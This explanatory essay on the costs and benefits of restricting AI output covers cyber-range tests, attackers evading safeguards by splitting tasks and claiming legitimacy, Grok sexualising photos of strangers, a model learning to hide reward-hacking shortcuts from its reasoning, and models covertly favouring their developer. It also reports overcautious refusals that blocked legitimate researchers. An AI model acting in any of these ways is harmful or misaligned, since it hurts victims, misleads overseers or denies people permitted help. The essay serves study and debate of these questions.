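Restrictions on hacking can now stop a model from carrying out an entire attack, not just from giving advice about one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into by itself. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of its ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a way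 in.

AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted way in. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to take control of the Windows systems in the research department. In December 2026 AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

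The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Without being told how to proceed, the models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges.

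A real company would be harder to attack than Zero Energy in some respects. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The network also had no cloud systems or real users, which removed some obstacles but also many of the weak points that attackers normally exploit.

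AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do, not how well the safeguards work. The tests also did not compare people's performance with and without AI, as the biology trials did. Still, on this network, an attacker who lost access to Astra and had to use the older GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone from reliable success to none, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting.

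Restricting the strongest model can prevent a great deal of harm, but only until an unrestricted model matches it. According to the AI Security Institute, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. The delay helps only if companies use it to repair their networks.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if, for instance, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

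### Misuse that got through

Developers also publish threat reports about misuse they have caught on their own services. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and decide how much ransom to demand. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets. The group had divided its attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm.

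Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the second case. The attackers got into only a few of their targets. They were slowed down partly because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public. No restriction caused these mistakes, and better models will probably make fewer of them.

OpenAI's reports describe more routine misuse. By October 2025, the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users in under two years, and it said they were mostly adding AI to familiar methods to work faster. Refusing these users may slow them down without preventing their crimes.

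Counting every refusal as a success can overstate how much harm refusals prevent, as a case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

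Threat reports can't supply the success rates that the formula needs. A developer can describe only the misuse it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. It rarely learns what happened to the people it turned away. Some will have switched to another model, as this user apparently did, and others will have given up. The reports prove that serious misuse gets past the restrictions, but they don't show how much more misuse there would be if the restrictions didn't exist.

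### What happened when Grok would undress anyone

The case of Grok in the winter of 2025–26 was close to a natural experiment, in which events change a rule and researchers can compare what happened before and after. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and runs inside the social network X. In late December 2025 users found that, without a jailbreak, they could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothing, and have it post the result in public.

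The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that it had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. Both estimates depend on what the person or program sorting the images counts as sexualised.

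On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. Within a week it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. When Reuters tested Grok around the end of the month, its public account was producing far fewer images than before.

But the restriction covered only part of the service. In private conversations, Reuters reporters sent Grok photos of themselves and colleagues, often warning it that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. The rival chatbots Reuters tried, including ChatGPT and Gemini, refused similar requests. Some of the activity had therefore probably moved from public replies to private conversations. Nobody seems to have measured how much moved to apps made for undressing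 people in photos, which the European Union has since banned.

Such apps had existed for years before Grok offered the same thing, but Grok increased the number of attempts. It put the tool next to the photo for free and showed the result to an audience that could include the victim's friends and colleagues. Thousands of people who would never have searched for a specialised app used it, and many of them presumably stopped once it took some effort. The existence of similar tools was therefore not enough to show that Grok added little risk.

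Other factors would have reduced the number of images somewhat even without the new limits. In the same weeks, regulators opened investigations, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the novelty may have worn off. But the fall was sudden and happened on the part of the service that xAI had restricted most, which is strong evidence that a restriction can prevent harm even when determined people can easily get around it.

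### Are the restrictions safety theater?

In 2022, when image generators were new, an essay that circulated on forums for AI safety researchers called public-facing censorship "safety theater". Its author compared it to the cleaning rituals of the COVID-19 pandemic, which looked protective but mainly reduced the public's trust in health authorities.

The author reasoned that a company would not release a model it truly believed could do something dangerous. Once others know enough to copy the model, somebody will offer an unrestricted version within months, so the filter mostly protects the original company from blame. A filter also hides a model's faults without fixing them, because the model can still produce everything the filter removes. And people who meet petty refusals in the name of safety may stop listening to warnings about more serious dangers.

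Several readers disagreed. One pointed to users who had tricked a bot built on the language model GPT-3 into making violent threats, and thought this justified some limits. The same reader doubted that filters fool anyone into thinking a model is safe, since most people can see that the filters are a patch. Another observed that a fake image can harm a third person, so a company may have someone to protect besides its users and itself. Someone also suggested, more hopefully, that learning to stop a model from producing pornography might teach researchers something about controlling models in general.

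The essay was right about how quickly others copy a restricted capability, and about the restrictions most people met in 2022, such as Midjourney's refusal to draw anything for the word "cervix", which protected nobody. But the reader who worried about third parties anticipated the Grok case almost exactly. The victims were neither users nor shareholders, and it made no difference to them whether other companies had limited their image tools out of conscience or fear of lawsuits.

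Because they have filters, developers now release models that they consider dangerous. The claim that a company would hold back a truly dangerous model has therefore held up worst. Without filters, Anthropic would have delayed Fable by weeks or months, and OpenAI began selling Astra, which it rated at the highest level of cyber risk on its own scale. If the filters work, they do more than create an appearance of safety, because they block public access to abilities that other models mostly lack. But they also make release possible, so a filter that fails can leave people worse off than if the company had never had one.

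### What a limit on output leaves untouched

The essay's point about concealed faults has held up better, and Google encountered a version of the problem in training. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. Developers also penalize models during training for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied such a penalty to the written reasoning as well.

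With the penalty, the shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. To some extent, the model had learned to omit its shortcuts from its reasoning instead of avoiding them. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought the penalty had largely solved the problem. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

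A penalty during training differs from a filter on what the public sees, so the result doesn't show that ordinary content restrictions make models deceptive. What a restriction can achieve depends on whether the output is itself harmful. A sexualised picture of a real person does its damage when people see it, so a service that never produces the picture prevents that damage. When a model takes a shortcut and writes a sentence about it, the sentence is only evidence of the shortcut. Removing the sentence leaves the shortcut in place and makes it harder to find.

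## What do restrictions cost the people who are refused?

Attackers are rare, so most people a restriction turns away mean no harm. Some lose half a minute rewording a question, while others can't use the model for their job at all. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for when a model regularly declines harmless or legitimate requests.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by collecting harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and counting the share that a model refuses. They also need to test the model on harmful requests, because a model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score on the first test. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) mentions two public test sets: OR-Bench, which measures only over-refusal, and FORTRESS, which measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks.

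Making a model stricter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and making it more lenient allows more of both. Anthropic made Fable 5 stricter in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got it to find software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for the increase.

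A small anonymous test from the same month, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

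The results show that the classifier wasn't separating coursework from dangerous research, though fifteen questions per subject are too few to prove that it was stricter with school biology than with virology. The overall figure of 36% depends mostly on the choice of subjects, and more philosophy questions would have lowered it. It also dates from before Anthropic repaired the biology classifier in August.

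Campbell and colleagues used a larger and more realistic sample, 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They tested models from 2024, so their rates are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%, counting vague, generic advice as a refusal. The models refused most often when students wanted to make a system harder to attack (43.8%) or to analyse malicious software (34.3%).

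Students who truthfully told a model that they were authorised to do the work were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). When the researchers removed the statement from the same tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have caused some refusals, though students may also have included it mainly when a request sounded suspicious. Attackers often pretend to have permission, and models may have learned to treat any such claim as a trick.

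### Contested but lawful subjects

In politics, people disagree about which requests are harmless. In August and September 2025, The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested eight models with the same 64 lawful requests. The requests covered disputed subjects, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory and who is responsible for the war in Ukraine. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a position, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one.

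| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% |
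| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% |

The American and French models explained every position, so users could get the information even when the model wouldn't write the post. Someone able to write a Facebook post loses fairly little from such a refusal. The two Chinese models also withheld some of the arguments, always on subjects that are sensitive in China.

Models had become more willing to answer since the group's first test in February 2024, when Google's model accepted 46% of a smaller set of requests and Anthropic's 36%. The early refusals were also one-sided. In an article republished by Stuff, the group's researchers recalled that every chatbot had refused to write a post against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, while most had written one in favour. A refusal rate can reveal this kind of bias only if the test includes both sides of each question.

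The researchers chose the subjects themselves, sent each request only once and tested only in English. The score also doesn't measure how a model handles harmful requests. Grok, for example, accepted every request in this test, and a few months later it was editing photos of strangers to remove their clothes.

### What people do after a refusal

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what users said about being blocked. They collected 1,123 Reddit posts about creative work with six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, and analysed a random sample of 130 posts, with 3,839 comments. All were from October 2024 or earlier.

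Some users approved of the restrictions, and one was glad that ChatGPT's image generator wouldn't make pornographic fakes. But many complained that filters treated horror and fantasy as violence, or romance and art as sexual content. One user couldn't ask for a "headshot", the ordinary word for a portrait photograph. Another found that Microsoft's Copilot wouldn't draw Batman marrying Catwoman but would draw the wedding of two less famous superheroes.

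Users often reworded a request repeatedly to find the word that had triggered the filter, and some turned to jailbreaks. Over-refusal therefore gives harmless people a reason to learn how to evade restrictions. Asking the chatbot what was wrong rarely helped, because it had no information about why the filter had acted and gave a made-up reason. One user worried so much about triggering warnings that they stopped trying new ideas and eventually stopped using the tool. Tests of over-refusal can't count the requests that people never send.

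When users could appeal, the process was slow. One user waited five months to get an OpenAI account back. Gao and colleagues also read the policies of 14 tools and found that only five clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action. Those appeals were mostly for account penalties, not individual refusals.

People are more likely to post when something has annoyed them, so these accounts can't show how common wrongful refusals are. They do show that people often lose more than the answer they were refused.

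### Biologists and security researchers on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, people who wanted it for their work had similar complaints. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the classifier flagged the word "cancer". Silicon Canals reported that the service sent the question "What are mitochondria" to a weaker model, and that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling triggered the classifier just by typing "Hello" in Claude Code. The classifiers also check the files that Fable 5 reads, so the researcher's disease modeling files may have caused the block.

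*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, found that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to her field, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, said in AIChief's *Security researchers raise alarms over Anthropic Fable's guardrails* that even asking for secure code got users downgraded to the weaker model. He found the problem understandable so soon after launch and guessed that the filter mostly looked for keywords. But the filter let through all 15 computer security questions in the anonymous test, so it must have been more selective than that.

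The classifiers also made it harder for outsiders to evaluate the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code, the service recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer. An evaluator who didn't search the logs could publish a score for Fable that partly measured the older model.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had expected complaints and said it was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

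The August fix mainly helped students, patients and doctors, who could now ask Fable about coursework, symptoms and lab results. It did much less for research biologists, whose dual-use questions still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable therefore "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

### Who bears the cost

Refusals affect some people more than others. A filter that most people never notice can make a model useless to a virologist, so how much refusals hinder someone depends more on their profession and subject than on the overall refusal rate.

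AI models also give less help with political criticism to people in countries where it is riskiest. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports a test that asked models for flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that permit it.

It is harder to judge how the effects of refusals vary by language. The Future of Free Speech warns that its English results may not hold for other languages and cultures. Someone writing in a second language presumably also finds it harder to work out which word caused a refusal and to replace it.

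### When a refusal is cheap and when it isn't

The argument for accepting wrong refusals is that each one usually wastes a few minutes, while a single attack could kill many people. Anthropic's classifier also blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past it gets answers to those requests and not to dangerous ones.

A restriction is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking harmless requests. The classifier in the earlier invented example prevented $1.6 million a year in break-in losses. If each wrong refusal wastes 50 cents' worth of a user's time, that classifier is worth having until it blocks 3.2 million harmless requests a year. The invented biology restriction saved 10,000 lives a decade, or 1,000 a year. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, that restriction would justify up to two billion wrong refusals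 a year. A developer can therefore reasonably accept far more false positives in biology than in ordinary cybersecurity.

But a few very expensive refusals can raise the average cost substantially, even if most cost little. Suppose that one wrong refusal in 10,000 delays the response to a break-in and costs the victim $50,000. The average cost of a wrong refusal then rises from 50 cents to about $5.50, and the cybersecurity classifier now stops being worthwhile at about 290,000 wrong refusals a year. A comparison that includes the rare disasters a restriction prevents should also include those it causes.

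In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

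The staff switched to running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The refusals did limited damage only because Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself, and a small company might have had neither.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine an attack while it is happening (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue has an interest in this conclusion because his business is built on open models. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

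Letting through anyone who claims to be a defender would also let through attackers, who make the same claim, as Soni and Singh note in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. OpenAI, whose technology had powered the rogue agent, later admitted Hugging Face to its program for vetted users. Vetting can solve the problem for defenders who apply before an attack, but few companies know in advance that they will need it.

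The case for accepting refusals is also weak when a restriction prevents little harm. Anthropic tested the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported and found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Blocking that behavior in Fable barely hindered attackers, who could use another model, but it caused more false positives for programmers. The safety margin may justify some of those false positives, but only if it keeps attackers from more dangerous abilities that they can't find elsewhere.

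Refusals also cause more trouble when AI agents do the work. A person who gets a refusal can reword the question, but an agent working alone may stop or leave a step undone. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of being refused by mistake, and the steps are independent, a task with 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. An error rate that is a minor nuisance in a chat can therefore make long tasks unreliable.

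## Why might the power to restrict be dangerous in itself?

A restriction that stops exactly what its controller wants stopped can do more damage than over-refusal, if the controller's target is criticism of a government or an unwelcome fact about a product. Ball and Hackemann make this argument in their position paper, whose full title warns that *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. It rests on four claims:

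1. The methods for restricting a model work the same way whatever they suppress.
2. A controller can change what they suppress cheaply and without users noticing.
3. A great many people get information from a few models.
4. Some controllers have reasons to misuse this power.

If all four are true, a developer that builds restrictions for safety also builds a means of controlling what people learn.

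### The methods work on any subject

Sharma and colleagues used a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects to train their classifiers. Suppose someone replaced "purifying restricted chemicals" on the forbidden list with "organising a strike", and added "the history of trade unions" to the permitted list. Every later step, from generating examples to setting the threshold, would work the same way. The resulting classifier would block a model from helping people plan a strike, while still letting it discuss past ones.

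The researchers who developed these methods saw the problem early. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) warned that efficient alignment techniques could produce systems for "misinformation, censorship, or oppression". A year later, Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "very legitimate concern" about censorship, fraud and misinformation. They pointed out that a developer who can train a model to be harmless can also "flip the sign" by multiplying the reward model's scores by minus one, so that the same training makes harmful replies more likely.

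According to Ball and Hackemann, a censor can just choose sympathetic people to compare the replies and brief them carefully, without flipping the sign. If these raters consistently mark criticism of a leader as harmful, the model learns to avoid it, just as it would learn to avoid helping with a robbery. A developer that trains from written rules instead can simply edit the rules.

Censorship can also work with a less reliable filter than safety requires, so methods that are still too weak to stop a weapon-maker may already be good enough to mislead a population. Suppose a filter stops 80% of attempts to get an answer. A poisoner who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts are independent. But if a million people each ask once about a minister's bribes, the filter keeps the answer from 800,000 of them. A censor can usually accept that a few persistent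 people will find out, and may not mind blocking harmless questions.

Ball and Hackemann describe the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance" against this, like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. However, jailbreaks protect only people who suspect that something is missing and know how to look for it.

It is also hard to tell why a model refused a request. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) notes that researchers still lack analyses that reliably separate political censorship from refusals meant to protect people.

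### How cheaply a controller can change the target

Ball and Hackemann compare three groups of methods by what someone would need in order to misuse them and how deeply the change would go:

| | Filtering the training data | Training after the main run | System prompts and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The main training process | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing needed | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
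| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The easiest methods have the shallowest effects, but a controller can combine them with deeper ones. It could use a system prompt to respond to this morning's news, then train the same rule into the next version of the model. Shallow methods also make it easier to avoid getting caught, because a controller can withdraw a system prompt when journalists start asking questions, leaving no trace in the model itself.

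Users would have trouble noticing either change. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reports that most developers keep their system prompts confidential, and that many models are told not to reveal them. Developers give some respectable reasons for this, such as making the prompts harder to attack. Companies that build products on a model may not know its full instructions either. As *Position is Power* (2025) explains, the model's developer writes the basic system prompt and other companies can only add to it.

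The evidence that prompts are easy to change and hidden is stronger than the evidence that they are precise. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. Some studies found that stating a value in the prompt made unsafe answers less frequent, while others found that models didn't reliably follow the prompt. A controller that edits a prompt may therefore get a result it didn't want. For example, an instruction to make Grok more "politically incorrect" also produced praise of Hitler. Such clumsy manipulation is easier to notice, but a controller with the time and money to train the model can probably be subtler.

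### Many users, few models, and reasons to steer them

Ball and Hackemann cite a Reuters survey of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The most common use was looking for information. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make the leading models, and the cost of training one keeps most competitors out.

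Newspaper owners have opinions too, but anyone can buy a copy and check what the paper printed. A chatbot answers each person privately and in different words, so users can't easily compare its answers. A slant too small to notice in one conversation could still affect millions of people.

A government's restrictions may also affect people outside its borders. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a developer might apply the strictest country's rules to all its users because making a separate version for each country is expensive. This is a prediction about incentives. A developer could avoid much of the expense by using a different system prompt or classifier in each country.

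Authoritarian governments already control newspapers, search engines and social media to protect their own account of events, and they have the same reason to control chatbots. Ball and Hackemann add that, according to the campaign group Freedom House, internet freedom has declined worldwide for 15 consecutive years, including in half of the countries it used to rank as free. Companies often have a financial motive. Bai and colleagues worried about developers who train models for "user engagement and persuasion", and an owner may also want a model to share his politics. Ball and Hackemann's main evidence that controllers act on such motives is China's content rules and the changes to Grok.

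The claim about methods is the best supported of the four, because it follows from how the training works. The claim about motives is certainly true of some controllers, but a motive doesn't show how often they act on it or how much an altered answer changes what people believe.

### When does a restriction become misuse?

Every restriction suppresses or alters something, so Ball and Hackemann propose two tests to distinguish misuse from ordinary restriction. A restriction is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information. It is also misuse if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

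Refusing to give a bomb recipe limits access to information. But the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Ball and Hackemann use as their standard, allows laws to limit freedoms to protect the rights of others, such as the right to life. The refusal also benefits nearly everyone, and the user can see it, so it passes both tests.

Suppose a voter asks for the main arguments against the governing party, and the model refuses because the government has ordered it to. This restriction violates freedom of expression and access to information, and keeps a few people in power at the voters' expense. If the voter instead asks where to vote, and the model links to the election authority because its own information may be out of date, the restriction protects voters from mistakes and treats supporters of every party alike.

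A single refusal may not show what kind of restriction caused it, so researchers compare matched requests. For example, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused requests about the same political activity at a different rate when the requests concerned China.

It is misuse for a general assistant to secretly favour its developer, but not for a shop's chatbot to recommend only the shop's own goods, since customers know whose chatbot it is and can go elsewhere. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for secret favouritism by asking models how likely the AI boom was to collapse, changing only the company in which the user was thinking of investing. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability of collapse when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose that the company's name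 had influenced the answer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

Betley and colleagues also asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different ones. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's than to those labelled as GPT's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

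These biases were often small, and the experiments don't show that anyone at either company introduced them deliberately. A bias that misleads an investor does the same harm whether or not it was intended. But Ball and Hackemann are concerned with deliberate misuse, and proving that would require evidence about the developer's decisions as well as the model's answers.

The tests leave some cases unsettled. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. A controller might also secretly restrict a model for a purpose that benefits the public. That restriction could pass both tests, even though users could not challenge it and would have no assurance that the next one would be as well meant.

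### Unchecked power that nobody has misused

Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that the power to restrict people makes them less free even when its holder treats them well. Pettit is a political philosopher in the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In this tradition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master remains kind. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another in a choice to the extent that he could interfere with it at will, with little difficulty or danger to himself, whether or not he ever does.

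Pettit compares this with two other accounts of freedom. Someone might use a chatbot only for recipes, though she could also ask it about corruption in her government. For Thomas Hobbes, she loses freedom only if something prevents her from doing what she wants, so a ban on corruption questions would leave her as free as before. Isaiah Berlin thought that every door should be open, including those a person has no wish to go through, so for him the ban would make her less free. Pettit adds that there should be no doorkeeper. On his account, she is dominated even while the chatbot answers everything, if its controller could block questions about corruption for any reason it likes.

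Berlin objected that, on Hobbes's account of freedom, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Similarly, people who stop asking a chatbot about subjects it refuses to discuss no longer get refusals, but they are hardly freer.

Pettit also recognises several kinds of interference, including removing one of someone's options, attaching a penalty to it, and misrepresenting it. A controller can do each of these, by refusing to answer a question, suspending the accounts of people who ask it, or slanting the answer. On this view, a slanted answer reduces freedom just as an open refusal does, even if the user is satisfied with it.

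*Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to technology companies, and argues that users need some control in return over the algorithms that affect them.

Misuse is something that may happen, and people should fear it less if the controller has a good record. The natural remedies are to choose trustworthy controllers, test models for bias and punish abuses. Domination exists as soon as the controller has unchecked power, and good intentions don't reduce it. Suppose two developers have identical restrictions, but one can change them overnight without telling anyone, while the other has to publish every change, give reasons and answer to an independent appeals body. Someone worried only about misuse would have no complaint against either until something went wrong, but Pettit would object to the first developer even before then.

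His remedies are therefore limits on power, including laws that bind whoever holds it, information and courts that let people challenge its use, and a share of control for the people who live under it. Under what he calls the tough-luck test, a system of decisions is acceptable if people who dislike a decision can see it as bad luck rather than as the work of someone hostile or indifferent to them. A virologist whose request a chatbot refuses could reasonably see the refusal that way if virologists had a hearing when the rule was made and she could appeal.

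Philosophers disagree about how much control people need over the rules that govern them. In his earlier work, Frank Lovett held that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even when the powerful write them for their own benefit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains. By that standard, a developer that publishes its rules and keeps to them has already done much to reduce domination. Pettit would ask whether users had any control over the content of those rules.

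Pettit's idea may imply that domination is everywhere. A stranger can take the last seat in a café before you get to it, but nobody thinks this makes the stranger your master. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination". One answer is that domination depends on how hard it is to leave. Someone who can easily find an equally good job depends little on the boss, and someone who can switch chatbots in a minute seems to depend even less on the developer of the first one. Pettit himself gives priority to basic liberties such as thought, speech and association. By this standard, a controller's power over what people can learn about their government would matter far more than its power to refuse a picture of Batman's wedding.

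According to Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, the risk to human rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are hidden, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. These conditions offer a practical way to separate serious cases from trivial ones. A chatbot used for jokes meets few of them, but one that an employer has built into all its work could meet all four.

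### What critics say in reply

The possibility of misuse proves little by itself, since people can misuse almost any tool. The power to restrict is a more particular concern because whoever controls a hosted model can change what it produces for every user at once. The maker of a printing press has no such control over what its customers print later.

Safety methods add to a government's power even if it can already ban a model. Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that the power to ban makes these methods unnecessary. But everyone can see a ban, and it deprives the country of the model's help with medicine and engineering. With restrictions, a government can keep that help and remove only the political content.

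Others trust the law. Courts in liberal democracies can stop a government from ordering censorship, and the European Union has rules against manipulative uses of AI. This protection is real where judges are independent, but it is uneven. Ball and Hackemann note that the US constitution would probably prevent the government from imposing censorship, but might to some extent protect a company that slants its own model.

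Competition is a more promising defence, because it lets users switch to another model. Ball and Hackemann agree, and want to preserve a variety of models because no single one can be neutral. Competition works well against open refusals, as when Hugging Face's staff switched models to analyse the attack on their company. But people who don't know that an answer is slanted have no reason to switch. Marciniak adds that a company which has built its data, security and staff training around one provider may find it expensive to leave, and that services that seem separate may depend on the same cloud provider. Competing developers in one country also have to obey the same government.

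Another reply is that removing the restrictions wouldn't remove the developer's influence, because the developer would still choose the training data and decide which answers to reward. Betley and colleagues, for example, found biases in ordinary answers that no filter had blocked. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) likewise treats the system prompt as only one of the places where a developer's values enter a model. The reply is correct, so an unrestricted model wouldn't be neutral, and rules covering only refusals would leave much of the developer's power untouched. But the restrictions still aren't harmless, because they let whoever controls them pick a precise subject and change that choice within hours.

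The most serious reply is that an unrestricted model gives power to its most dangerous user. Bai and colleagues built models that would help with a bank robbery, and concluded that developers would have to curb harmful uses more directly as models became more powerful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) noted that if developers release models openly, harmful uses become hard to limit, but if a few organisations keep the models to themselves, most people lose access to the technology.

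Restrictions move power from users to controllers, so whether they make people safer depends on which of the two is more dangerous. In biology it is probably the user, because one person might kill thousands and a controller gains little from suppressing instructions for growing a virus. In politics it is usually the controller, because a government that decides what every voter reads can do much more damage than a single voter with a persuasive essay. This is a reason to accept strict limits on AI output about weapons and to be suspicious of similar limits on output about politics.

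### When the controller is the dangerous user

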